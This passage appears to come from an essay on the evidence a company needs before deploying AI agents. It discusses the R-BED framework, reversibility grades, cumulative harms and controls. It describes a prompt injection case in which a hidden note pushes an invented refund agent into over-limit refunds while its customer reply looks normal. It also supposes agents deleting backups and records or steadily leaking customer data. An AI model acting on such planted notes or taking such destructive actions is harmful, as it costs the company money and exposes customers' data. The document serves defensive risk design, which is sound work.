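*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) avoids this problem. Risk-Based Evaluability Design is a method for deciding whether a company has enough evidence to deploy an AI system. It classes a severe or irreversible harm as "high-consequence" however good the controls are. Better controls reduce the remaining risk, but the company still has to meet the stricter rules for high-consequence harms. Boeing did the opposite with the 737 MAX when it put a fault in a lower class because it expected pilots to correct it.

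Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four grades: those with no external effect, those a system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. The company chooses the lowest grade that requires a person's approval. For high-consequence harms, the company must measure whether its controls work, and the evidence cannot come only from the team that built or runs the system. It credits a human reviewer as a control only after planting errors in a realistic workload and counting how many the reviewer catches.

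Srivastava works through the example of an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, a note hidden in the material the agent reads gets it to attempt a refund above its limit, while its reply to the customer may look correct. In a new test, an independent check on the company's server blocks all 60 forced attempts. The check's true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, which Srivastava accepts for a small trial with human approval but not for general release. He also points out that restricting the trial to 5% of customer requests limits only its scale, so a separate control has to prevent the harm itself.

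R-BED also ranks risks by how closely a company should monitor them, but its rules have a gap. A moderate but irreversible harm, such as showing one customer's address to another, goes in the second-highest of four tiers, "never below", if the company has verified its controls, has current evidence and can detect problems fast. Read literally, that rule does not apply if the controls are weak. If few customers are exposed, the harm then falls to the third tier, where a person reviews it every three months instead of every month. Srivastava probably did not intend this, since a company would then watch a risk less closely because its controls are worse.

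Nobody has tested R-BED in practice. The figures in its example are invented, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses that still need testing, including whether different reviewers would agree on which harms are high-consequence. His central rule depends less on the results of those tests than the detailed tiers do, because its reasoning is simple. A control can fail without anyone noticing, so a company should not use it as a reason to stop checking.

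### Reversible steps that add up

Grading actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose an agent saves storage by keeping the company's backups for one day instead of 30. The next day it deletes 40,000 customer records that it mistakes for duplicates. The company can undo either step on the day it happens, but two days later the last backup containing those records is gone.

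Information can leak in the same way. Reading one customer's record changes nothing, but an agent that reads 200 records a day and copies each into a report for an outside contractor will disclose 73,000 in a year.

Auditors add up small errors for a similar reason, and the company can do the same with an agent's small actions. It could limit the number of records an agent reads, exports or deletes, as it limits daily refunds. It also needs limits over longer periods, because a daily limit would not stop the slow leak to the contractor. It can also apply segregation of duties, so an agent that deletes records cannot change how long the company keeps backups.

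Another approach is to judge the whole sequence of actions. Srivastava recommends comparing everything an agent did, in order, with a written description of what it may do. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which took account of what an agent had read earlier, caught attacks that a simpler rule missed. The difficulty is knowing which combinations to look for. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and nobody will examine them all. Société Générale overlooked cancelled trades for a similar reason.

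It is easier to start from the harms, because the retailer has only a few outcomes that it cannot undo: money leaves the company, private data leaves the company, or the last copy of something disappears. It can put a strong barrier against each one without predicting everything that could cause it. For example, if no agent can destroy the last backup, the retailer has much less need to know which mistakes could lead an agent to try.

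Small changes to the agent itself can also add up. Under R-BED's default rules, the smallest class of change, such as a slight rewording of an agent's instructions, triggers at most a review of earlier test results. After fifty such edits, the company may be relying on tests of what is in effect a different agent. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not cover this and suggests that companies set their own limit on accumulated changes.

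### Actions nobody can classify

A company often doesn't know whether it can undo an action, and this can vary with the circumstances. A long-standing supplier will probably return a duplicate payment, but a stranger may not. A tool that writes files might replace a rough draft or the only copy of a contract. The company therefore has to classify each action together with its target, instead of giving each tool a permanent label. Its first guesses about what can be undone may also be too optimistic, as Waghmare and Sufi's review of their draft ratings suggested.

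Under R-BED, a company may not treat an unanswered question as evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about AI risk in general, citing the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people correctly said there was no proof of a coming pandemic but were wrong to act as if they were safe.

Yet if a company requires approval for every action it can't classify, approval may become the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. The company can answer some of the questions by having staff perform the action on a copy of the system, try to reverse it, and check that they have not erased anyone else's work. This test doesn't work for an email to a customer or a payment to another bank, because the copy does not include the customer or the other bank.

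The company can limit the reach of those actions even if it doesn't know whether they can be reversed. Suppose the agent gains access to a supplier's ordering system, and nobody knows whether the supplier will reinstate a cancelled order. The company could let the agent cancel one order a day, worth no more than $40, and ask a person to approve anything larger. If the cancellations turn out to be final, the company will have lost at most $40 a day while it finds out.
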